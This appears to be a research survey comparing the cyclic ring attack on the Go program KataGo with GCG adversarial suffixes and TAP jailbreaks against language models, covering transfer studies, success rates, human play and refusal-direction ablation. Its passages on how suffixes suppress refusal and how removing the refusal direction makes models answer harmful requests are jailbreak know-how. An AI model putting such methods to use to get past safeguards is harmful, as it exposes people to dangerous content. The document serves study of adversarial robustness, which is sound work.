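Zou and colleagues suggested that the attack worked best on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, making it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks transfer much better between a network and its copy than between networks trained independently. If the same is true of chat models, the attack may have done poorly on Claude 2 only because the researchers had no copy of Claude 2 on which to search for suffixes. A filter that seemed to screen messages before they reached Claude may also have lowered the attack's success rate.

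They proposed to test the idea by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In a partial test, suffixes optimised on Llama models that had learned from Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a set of black-box models, but that average does not show whether success on Claude itself improved. Copying also cannot fully explain the results, since the original suffixes worked fairly often on PaLM-2 and Claude 1, which Vicuna was not built to imitate.

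### Later tests of transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that suffixes optimised on some models do not reliably work on others, contrary to what many people had concluded from the 2023 results. They repeated the search three times for each of three of the original combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, then measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers on 13 open models. Some suffixes transferred to a few weakly safeguarded models, but the average increase was zero on the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and on one version of the Starling model.

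These three models had learned from people's or other models' preferences between answers, whereas the more vulnerable ones had mostly learned by imitating good answers. Optimising suffixes directly on preference-trained models did not reliably make them comply. Suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not work on the 13-billion version, or vice versa. Suffixes optimised for the 13-billion version raised its share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after at most 24 hours, so a longer search might have found more effective suffixes.

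They reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI may have blocked such attacks in the meantime, so the GPT-4 result is hard to interpret. The open models are better evidence because nobody could change them between the two studies. In the published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers dropped the original title's blanket denial and concluded more carefully that transfer is poor and inconsistent.

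Meade and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to the idea that copying helps attacks, fine-tuning a base Llama 2 model on answers from the chat version. On five sets of unsafe requests without adversarial suffixes, the copy gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time on average, about the same as the original. But GCG found effective suffixes for the copy within its first few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to attack.

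The evidence for universality across requests was stronger. On the models trained by imitation, suffixes that worked on the requests used in the search generally worked on new ones, including requests on other subjects such as hate speech.

Success rates also depend heavily on how researchers choose the requests and score the answers. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, list a success rate of 19.5% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 84% in the original experiment. They used different requests, and a trained classifier judged the answers. A common method that needs less computation counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same attacks with this method and with GPT-4o,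 which judged whether the answers were harmful. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the success rate was 93.3% by the phrase method and 62.6% by GPT-4o's judgments. Part of the apparent decline since 2023 may therefore come from stricter scoring.

A suffix that does not transfer directly to another model can still be a good starting point for a search on that model. Liu and colleagues started a modified search on Llama 2 from suffixes found on three other models, which raised the success rate from 19.5% to between 25.2% and 29.6%. Starting from a suffix found on Llama 2 itself raised it to 39.0%, so part of the gain came from splitting the search into two stages rather than from similarities between the models.

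The largest study of individual suffixes helps explain why the results vary so much. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models. Some of the resulting 10,000 suffixes per model worked on a wide range of requests and others on hardly any. Some failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would work on both. How a suffix shifts the model's internal activations predicts transfer better, as a later section explains.

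With so much variation, an experiment with three or four suffixes can easily misrepresent how well suffixes transfer. The 2023 result is real, since later researchers reproduced its most striking part, but it depended on particular suffixes and pairs of models. It does not show that chat models in general share a weakness that one string can exploit.

### Optimised suffixes on current models

The agent study by Hofer and colleagues is the most direct recent test of transfer to commercial models. They optimised strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They kept only tasks on which the attack had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which favours the attacker. The strings worked between 22% and 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

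The pattern fits the suggestion that related training helps transfer, though the earlier failures between two Llama 2 models show that being in the same family is not always enough. These tests are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because they measured whether an agent would follow an intruder's instructions rather than whether a chat model would answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

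Readable attacks did better in the same study. In a method called TAP, a language model writes attack messages in ordinary language and revises them after seeing how the target responds. TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded 4.7% of the time and the transferred GCG strings less than 1% of the time, but this comparison is uneven because TAP could query GPT-5 during its search and GCG could not.

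A model that resists suffixes transferred from other models may still be vulnerable to a search run directly on it, which requires access to its weights. Results of such searches on recent open models vary widely with the quality of the search. Tan and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on only 4.0% of standard harmful requests. But they evaluated 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, about a thirteenth of the original search budget, so the low rate reflects the limited search as much as the model. *Claudini* (2026) reports that search algorithms written by AI agents succeeded on up to 80% of test requests against a related OpenAI model that screens messages for safety, compared with 48% for the best earlier algorithm.

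Published tests of the leading commercial models mostly use other attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models against four families of automated attack, none of which used optimised suffixes. Under TAP, the most successful attack, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 8.5% of 7,826 requests, Claude Fable 5 to 5.0% and Fable 5.1 to 8.8%. Fixed disguises, such as putting the request in code, worked at most 0.2% of the time on the two models on which they were tried.

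The research organisation FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measured what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models at more than $14,000. Their attacks recombined known techniques, and the results are not broken down to show the effect of optimised suffixes.

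Developers' headline results don't show how models respond to unreadable strings either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions.

There appears to be no public figure for how often optimised suffixes get the newest commercial models to answer dangerous requests, whether the suffix is transferred from an open model or found by a search on the commercial model itself. Only the developers, and testers they give access to, can test suffixes found by direct search.

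## How people fare with the same inputs

Some inputs are hard for everyone, so a system that fails on them may do no worse than a person. It therefore helps to know how people handle the inputs that defeat KataGo and chat models. In Go, people have played against the adversary and have tried its strategy against the programs. A fair test of people on attack strings is much harder to set up.

### Novices against the adversary

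Tony Wang, a co-lead author on the KataGo attack paper, is a novice Go player. He played the cyclic adversary at 600 visits per move, the setting at which it beats KataGo. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records two games, which he won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. He beat the earlier pass adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points on a board with 361 intersections.

One player, who knew what the adversary was trying to do, played all four of those games. Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on KGS, a public Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. Its trap worked on other programs there, but human novices beat it, so the result does not depend on one person.

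The test still favours people, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. Nobody can repeat that training against a person, who would soon start learning from the losses. The adversary also used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies, but the team doubts that a better model of the opponent would have helped, because the attack transferred poorly even to some other versions of KataGo. The games show that novices do not share KataGo's error, but not whether people have errors of their own that training against them would find.

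People avoid the error without having practised on it. According to Wu, KataGo's creator, a notable case of a large ring in danger comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes news in the Go world. Most amateurs have presumably never seen one. They probably cope because they know the rule of capture and can follow a chain around the board by eye and count its liberties.

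### People who learned the strategy

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, studied the adversary's game records and then used its strategy himself, without computer help during play. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo unconnected with the team. It was then the strongest program available on the server. In the game he lost, he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. With so few games, a 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 68% to almost 100%.

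He also beat the same program after giving it a nine-stone handicap, so it had nine stones on the board before he played his first. A professional with that advantage would win almost every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero even when they searched 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network was one that Wu had recently trained for a tournament, and it was probably at least as strong as the adversary's main victim. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, whereas the adversary had won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero. Different settings could explain part of that gap, but the 95% interval for Pelrine's win rate in those nine games has a lower bound of about 30%. A person who understands the idea can adjust to a program that plays differently, while the adversary kept predicting KataGo's moves.

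Wang and colleagues list independent wins by other people against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A thread on the Online Go Server forum, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, shows how players worked out the method from the published games. They quickly saw that they had to surround a ring from inside and outside, and that getting KataGo to build one was harder. One player got a KataGo program to give up a large group but still lost because they had fallen too far behind in the rest of the game. Another reported a win, apparently by the same method, against a version limited to 50 playouts (a measure of search close to visits), which is a far weaker opponent than Pelrine's. A later section covers people's games against programs retrained to resist the attack.

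### The dispute over "superhuman"

In early 2023, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players could beat the best programs. In the discussion that followed, which Wu joined, one commenter objected that a training algorithm, not a person, had found the exploit, using a great deal of computation, and that people had then carried it out. The commenter compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to train a strategy against him, and asked whether a person who won with that strategy would really have beaten Carlsen unaided.

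Another participant replied that anyone preparing to play Carlsen would study his games with a computer and use any refutation it found. How people learned the strategy affects how much credit they deserve, but not how well KataGo plays against it. A third participant expected Carlsen to have an answer ready, and this point matters most. A human champion who lost to a trick would look for a defence before the next game, while a program with fixed weights will fall for the same trick again, as JBXKata005 did in all 15 of its games with Pelrine.

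Someone else asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since the adversary had faced it at up to ten million visits and he had faced it at 100,000. The answer was that both settings are far above human level. By the researchers' estimate, KataGo overtakes the highest-rated human at about 128 playouts per move, and at 512 it is more than 500 points ahead on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess and Go. On that scale, a player who is d points ahead should score

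E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 500 points means winning about 95% of games.

The argument is hard to settle with ratings. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which by the same formula would put it about 620 rating points above KataGo and more than 1,100 above the best human, even though a novice beats it.

By 2024, Wu and Adam Gleave, who led the research, had both qualified the word "superhuman". Gleave said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his team now wrote "typically superhuman", and that the team had beaten its newer adversarial programs fairly easily too. Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Wu's description fits the evidence well, although researchers have searched hard for KataGo's worst case and nobody has searched for a professional's in the same way.

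### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to defeat the program. That can be true only of formal matches, because Pelrine and others had already beaten it.

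Shin had a head start of two stones in each game, which the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the handicap and the extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances.

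Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. He started the third 18.5 points ahead, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), and won it by 11.5. KataGo therefore made up at least 12 points in the second game and 7 in the third. It outplayed him even in the games he won, and would probably have won the match on equal terms.

Shin seems to have won by ordinary play. The margins in these games were small, whereas the ring attack usually ends with one side ahead by dozens of points. In the deciding game the two sides mostly competed for territory, without heavy fighting in the middle of the game. In the second game Shin chose an opening known as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long and complicated sequence that Go programs used to misplay, but developers have since trained programs to handle it. According to 羊城晚报, he chose it because it settled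 much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by playing well. Pelrine, who is far weaker, gave a KataGo program nine stones and won by exploiting its weakness. The comparison is rough because the two programs were different versions at different settings, but the gap between average-case and worst-case strength is very large.

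### Reading an unreadable string

A person who reads a dangerous request followed by twenty meaningless tokens still understands the request. Someone at a help desk would probably ignore the string or ask what it was for, and would have no more reason to comply than without it. Zou and colleagues did not test their suffixes on people, however, so their experiments do not confirm this expectation.

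Showing people the adversarial suffixes would also be an incomplete test, for the same reason as in Go. GCG fitted the suffixes to particular models, and many fail even on other models. If people ignored them, we would learn only that people do not share those models' weakness, not whether a comparable search aimed at a person could find a string that works. No such search is possible, because a person has no readable gradient and would remember earlier attempts.

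The two attacks also differ in what people can do with them. Pelrine took a general idea from the game records and applied it in new positions, against programs that the adversary had hardly beaten. People can copy a suffix but can't compose one by reasoning about which token should come next. The equivalent of copying a suffix in Go is looking up a game that a program once lost and replaying the key moves. In the LessWrong discussion, the research team contrasted the ring attack with exploits of that kind, which depend on repeating a specific sequence.

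When people write jailbreaks by hand, they use ordinary language, with invented scenarios or disguised requests, and a reader can usually guess why such a message might work. Similarly, Go players can describe the program's mistake in the ring attack in terms they already use, such as liberties and captured groups. A reader can't get a comparable description of the model's mistake from an adversarial suffix.

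### Images that sway people slightly

Image research suggests that intuition about what people would ignore is not fully reliable. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool a group of image networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. Viewers choosing between two labels, such as cat and dog, made more mistakes on the altered pictures. The alterations had much less effect when the researchers turned the pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. Those pictures were just as noisy, so noise alone cannot explain the mistakes.

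In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two copies of the same picture, each altered to make networks classify it as a different object, and asked, for example, which copy looked more like a cat. Neither copy looked much like a cat, but people picked the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

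These effects are small. The same alterations can make a network confidently name the wrong object, while a person with time to look still names the right one. But the effects suggest that human vision faintly registers some of the patterns that networks rely on and people appear not to use. People and networks may therefore differ partly in how much weight they give these patterns, rather than in whether they detect them. Whether anything similar happens when people read text is a separate question. An experiment to test this would have to look for small shifts in judgement as well as outright compliance.

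### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Language models also fail on some plain questions that contain no attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a panel available in mid-2026 had got it wrong, so the collection results from a mild search for failures.

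They put each question to 18 models, most of them newer than the panel, six times each. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model gets a whole group right when it has to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row. If cⱼ of the six answers to question j were correct, the score for the group is

C(c₁, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₂, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₃, 4)/C(6, 4) × C(c₄, 4)/C(6, 4)

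where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The measure is severe. A model that gives 23 correct answers out of 24 scores 5/15, or one third, for that group.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it got wrong only on some tries.

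Four people answered each original question without tools, and they were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final set. This figure can't be compared directly with the models' 85.8%, because people did not answer the variants or repeat the questions. It also overstates people's accuracy, since Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four solved. On single tries, the best models probably do at least as well as one person working alone.

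People and models differ more clearly in which questions they find hard. Over the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). The order was reversed for models, which scored 98% on the mathematical tasks and 83% on the visual ones. The models were tested on a smaller set of questions, so only the order is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

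Some failures were also specific to one version of a question. In one group of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries in total, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures. A person would see all four as versions of the same task. This pattern resembles an attack that transfers between models, although nobody had optimised the question to cause failures.

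In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. People make this kind of mistake too. On one question about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

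## Why Go networks misjudge large rings of stones

KataGo handles ordinary fights over captured groups extremely well, so its failure on rings needs a specific explanation. The best-known one comes from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who posted an early version under the name lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. He suspects that the network judges a group by something like walking along it in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until it runs out of stones. On a large ring the walk would never end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and judge the group to be much safer than it is.

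### Two ways to count liberties

Let G be a group of stones and E(s) the set of empty points next to stone s. The number of liberties is the size of the combined set:

| ⋃ E(s) |, taken over all stones s in G

A point that touches several stones counts only once, so a program that counts step by step needs a record of the points it has already counted.

The other candidate is a running sum. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total it receives from one neighbour and passes the result to the next, but not back to the neighbour it came from. Wu's version also subtracts something for empty points that the group touches from more than one side. This method needs no record of which stones have been counted. It works on a group that branches without forming a loop, because there is only one route between any two stones. On a ring, the total can travel all the way round and count the same stones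 again. Programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark the places a routine has already visited.

Wu thinks the running sum comes naturally to a convolutional network, the kind KataGo used at the time of the attacks. Each convolution computes a value for a point from the three-by-three block around it, so information crosses the board one point at a time. KataGo's network can also gather information from the whole board within a single layer. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says he added this so that a local decision could take account of a distant ko fight or the score. But a summary of the whole board does not necessarily show whether a particular chain of stones has closed on itself.

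### A worked ring

Suppose 16 stones form the border of a five-by-five square, numbered 1 to 16 around it. Stones 2, 6, 10 and 14 each touch one liberty and the others touch none, so the ring has four liberties. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties at stone i. In each round, every stone passes one total clockwise and another anticlockwise. After t rounds, stone i has received

Cᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ₋₁ + Cᵢ₋₁(t − 1) from one side, and

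Aᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ₊₁ + Aᵢ₊₁(t − 1) from the other,

where both totals start at zero and stone 16 is next to stone 1. The stone's reading is ℓᵢ + Cᵢ(t) + Aᵢ(t). The table follows stone 16, which has no liberty of its own. In the last column, an enemy stone has replaced stone 8, which also had none.

| Rounds | Received from each side | Reading in the ring | Reading in the broken ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
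| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 32 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

After 32 rounds, the totals have gone around the intact ring twice in each direction, and a group with four liberties is counted as having 16. In the broken ring, the totals stop at the two ends, and within 14 rounds each of the 15 remaining stones has the correct total of 4. The intact ring also gives the right answer after eight rounds, but the totals don't show when to stop, and the right number of rounds depends on the size of the ring.

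The example illustrates the hypothesis and is not a measurement. Nobody has found such totals inside KataGo.

### Liberties or eyes

A real network probably computes something less tidy. In a comment on Du's *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (2023), a study of the program Leela Zero, Wu wrote that he would expect a network to track "fighting liberties", the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture a group. For example, a group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a connection first. Wu expects the network to use many rules of thumb that nearly always work, rather than one clean algorithm.

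Miscounted liberties alone do not explain why KataGo misjudges large rings for so long. According to Wu, KataGo's inputs mark every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so the network has to work out the count itself only for groups with four or more. KataGo's estimate of its chances often collapses only one move before the capture, when the ring can have so few liberties left that the inputs already give the correct number.

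Go networks might misjudge large rings of stones because they miscount eyes. None of the inputs gives the number of eyes, and Wu reports that in his own experiments the networks seemed to make exactly the same mistake with eyes as with liberties. Two eyes make a group safe, so a network that counted one eye twice would treat the ring as permanently alive. Overcounting liberties should have a less consistent effect, because a group with many liberties can still die if everything around it is safe. For this reason, Wu advised researchers to study eyes first.

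In the Go Magic interview he mentions a rule of thumb about false eyes, points that look like eyes but do not keep a group alive. Roughly, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for some rings, in which two apparently false eyes both work because the stones around them are connected through the rest of the ring. People also make this mistake at first, but usually understand it once someone explains it. The rule can't explain the cyclic attack by itself, because it makes a ring look weaker than it is, whereas in the attack KataGo overestimates how safe its own ring is. It is still another example of a habit that works on ordinary groups and fails on loops.

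### Positions with the ring intact and broken

The most direct evidence comes from comparing nearly identical positions. When Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring while keeping the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. Wu described this as consistent across many positions but gave no counts.

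Wang and colleagues examined three such pairs. For the first, they swapped the colours of two adjacent stones in a position built by hand. For the second, they changed the colour of one stone in a position from a real game, and for the third, they moved one stone by a single point in a position based on one of the adversary's games. These edits did not change the liberties or safety of any group or the best next move, and they shifted the score by at most one point. In the first two pairs, the ring could not be saved on either board, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. If KataGo misjudged the ring simply because the fight was large and complicated, it should have misjudged both boards about equally.

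To find where the difference arises, the team compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. At layer 25 of about 40, the activations for the intact and broken rings were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly in the third, where the ring was alive anyway. They showed nothing unusual in a control pair, where the ring was already open and the edit made no difference to it.

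The researchers also compared KataGo with a later version that its developers had trained partly on ring positions. When the ring was intact, this training changed the values in the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring had. Together, the two comparisons link the channels to the error more firmly than the first alone.

Wang and colleagues say the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause of the error, because versions of the network diverge in earlier layers. The most recent of nine versions, which had trained the most on rings, differed little from the others up to about layer 11, but the gap became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. The researchers also did not alter the layer 26 channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. A running total that has grown too large would fit the pattern, but so would any other signal that responds to rings.

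Some of KataGo's errors do not involve a closed ring. The team's expert thought the network probably treats a ring with one stone missing as complete, perhaps because it counts stones it can connect at will as already connected. Partway through its training, the adversary also beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by capturing large groups that were mostly not rings. The network thus seems to have trouble judging the liberties of big groups in general, and rings seem to be the case in which the error persists despite some search.

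Wu reports seeing the same mistake in all four independently trained programs he tested. If so, the cyclic adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo probably had more to do with playing style than with better judgement of rings.

### How rarely rings matter in training

Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Even in those games, the ring often survives by chance, so a network that overrates it still predicts the right result. The network therefore loses very little accuracy by using a running sum, while a correct count would take up more of its capacity and be harder to learn.

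KataGo trained on 56.6 million games before the attack, so a pattern found in only 0.1% of them would still have appeared in 56,600 games. Although large rings are rare, the network may have encountered thousands of them without much pressure to change its rule. Small loops, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers are enough to recognise them, so networks handle them well.

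When KataGo's developers began starting a few tenths of a percent of self-play games from ring positions, the network's predictions for many of these positions changed greatly within two months. Wu took this as a sign that rings had been far rarer in self-play before then. Nobody seems to have published a count of rings in KataGo's games, so the 0.1% figure is still an expert's estimate.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, meaning that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons even if the details were wrong. In the later Go Magic interview, he said people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. By then, a Go program built without convolutions had also lost to ring attacks, as a later section describes. That weakens the part of his account that blames convolution, but a network without convolutions could still have learned a running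 sum.

### Why deep search does not find the danger

KataGo's search values a move by averaging the network's estimates of the positions that could follow. If the network rates the ring as safe until it is captured, only the lines that reach the capture lower the move's value. Suppose the search examines 1,000 positions beyond a move, and the ring is captured in ten of them. If KataGo's estimated chance of winning is 1% in those ten and 99% in the rest, the average is still 98%.

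The search also rarely reaches those lines, because a network that rates a ring as safe is unlikely to give a high probability to moves that attack or defend it. As a rough illustration, suppose each move in the capturing sequence gets a fifth of the visits that reach the position before it. The search then completes a six-move sequence in one visit out of 15,625, and an eight-move sequence in one out of 390,625. In ten million visits, it completes the shorter sequence 640 times and the longer one about 26 times. A real search shifts its effort once it finds a bad result, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but they show why a trap only two moves longer can take much more search to find.

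Wang and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. They took six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. With 5,000 visits, KataGo didn't find a correct move in any of them. With 500,000, it found a correct move in five of the six. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. The adversary's later traps were longer, and some worked even when KataGo used a billion visits.

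Once a person sees that a ring is short of liberties, they can apply that knowledge to every line they consider. KataGo's search does not correct the network during the game, so the search has to find the danger again in each branch.

### Self-play and the search horizon

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) identifies self-play as the likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning may stop exploring and settle on a method of judging groups that fails badly on rings. For example, if both copies of KataGo rated a ring as safe, neither would have a reason to attack it. The ring would survive, its owner would often win, and the result would reinforce the wrong estimate.

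Wu's hypothesis describes which wrong rule the network learned, and the self-play account explains why training did not correct it, so the two are compatible. But they imply different results for other methods. If self-play is the main problem, training against more varied opponents should help even if the network's design stays the same.

Another possible explanation is a horizon problem, in which the adversary delays the loss until it is too many moves away for the network to detect or the search to reach. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks on Go programs, thought those attacks looked like this. Wu replied that most of them were still ring attacks. The horizon does matter for the search, as the longer traps show, but it does not explain the paired positions, in which opening the ring removes the error although the fight and the best next move stay the same.

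*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language model that plays Go. It used pairs of positions in which the same move leaves a group with exactly one liberty on one board but not on the other. The model judged both boards correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered that the group had one liberty on both. It was also less accurate on larger groups. The model is very different from KataGo, so the parallel is loose, but it too seems to respond to how a threatened group looks without reliably counting its liberties.

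### Looking for the calculation inside a network

Researchers have traced how Leela Zero makes a related judgement, whether a ladder will work. A ladder is a chase in which the defender, always one move from capture, runs diagonally across the board. It works for the attacker unless one of the defender's stones lies in the path. Du built 50 pairs of boards with and without such a stone. On average, Leela Zero's network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% when the path was clear and 3% when it was blocked.

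Du then copied activations from the blocked board into the network as it processed the clear one. Copying a single channel in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in the network's judgement, while copying the next most important channel produced 15.7%. This kind of causal evidence is missing for rings. But it was much harder to explain how the network computes that channel. A set of 154 contributing components across four layers accounted for only about 40% of the channel's effect.

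According to the same study, information in Leela Zero can travel at most two points per block of layers. The 32 rounds of passing totals in the worked ring would therefore take 16 of its 40 blocks. Du chose Leela Zero partly because KataGo receives ladders and liberty counts as inputs, and listed liberty counting as a possible next project that might explain the cyclic attack. A small group looked into a related problem but did not get far.

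*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) studied KataGo and found that most of the patterns behind its evaluations involve many stones at once. The paper shows which stones jointly affect an evaluation, but it does not explain how the network decides whether a group is safe.

No published study appears to have tested Wu's mechanism directly. One test would copy the unusual channels at layer 26 from a broken ring into an intact one and see whether KataGo's estimate changes. A stricter test would look for a count of eyes or liberties in the activations and check whether it keeps growing with each layer on a ring but levels off on an open chain.

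## What a suffix changes inside a language model

Nobody has yet confirmed how KataGo misjudges a ring, but researchers know more about how adversarial suffixes work. In small open language models, they have blocked information flowing from a suffix, or copied the suffix's effects into other runs, and the models' answers changed.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list at every layer. Only attention carries information between tokens, from earlier ones to later ones. The chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the activations at the last of these tokens, so a suffix can change that first token only by changing those activations.

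### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activations on 128 harmful requests with those on 128 harmless ones. If μ is the average activation at some layer and template token for the harmful requests, and ν is the average for the harmless ones, the difference is

r = μ − ν

They computed r for every layer and every template token after the request. They then used a separate set of requests to choose the refusal direction, which is the vector that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

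When the researchers added r to the activations at its layer, models refused harmless requests. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. With only two numbers per activation, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (3, 2), then r̂ · x is 3.4 and x′ is (0.96, −0.72), which has no component left along r̂. After this change at every layer and token, models complied with many harmful requests that they had refused before. The result held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Most scores for general ability barely moved, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell.

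*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) later reported an even clearer result in a model from the Llama 3 family. Removing the direction eliminated all refusals of harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 93.8% of harmless ones.

The refusal direction is named for its effect, and what it represents is less certain. Arditi and colleagues note that it could represent harm or danger, or something people have no word for. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradients instead of averages and found several that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basic directions with non-negative weights controls refusal too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals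 on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacked an ability. Each kind had its own direction, although steering the model along any of them had much the same effect. A single refusal direction is therefore a good measure of whether a model is about to refuse, but it does not fully explain what makes the model refuse.

Arditi and colleagues used this gauge to study one adversarial suffix in a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length, and measured how closely the activations at the last token aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was high for the requests alone and with random suffixes, but dropped to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix.

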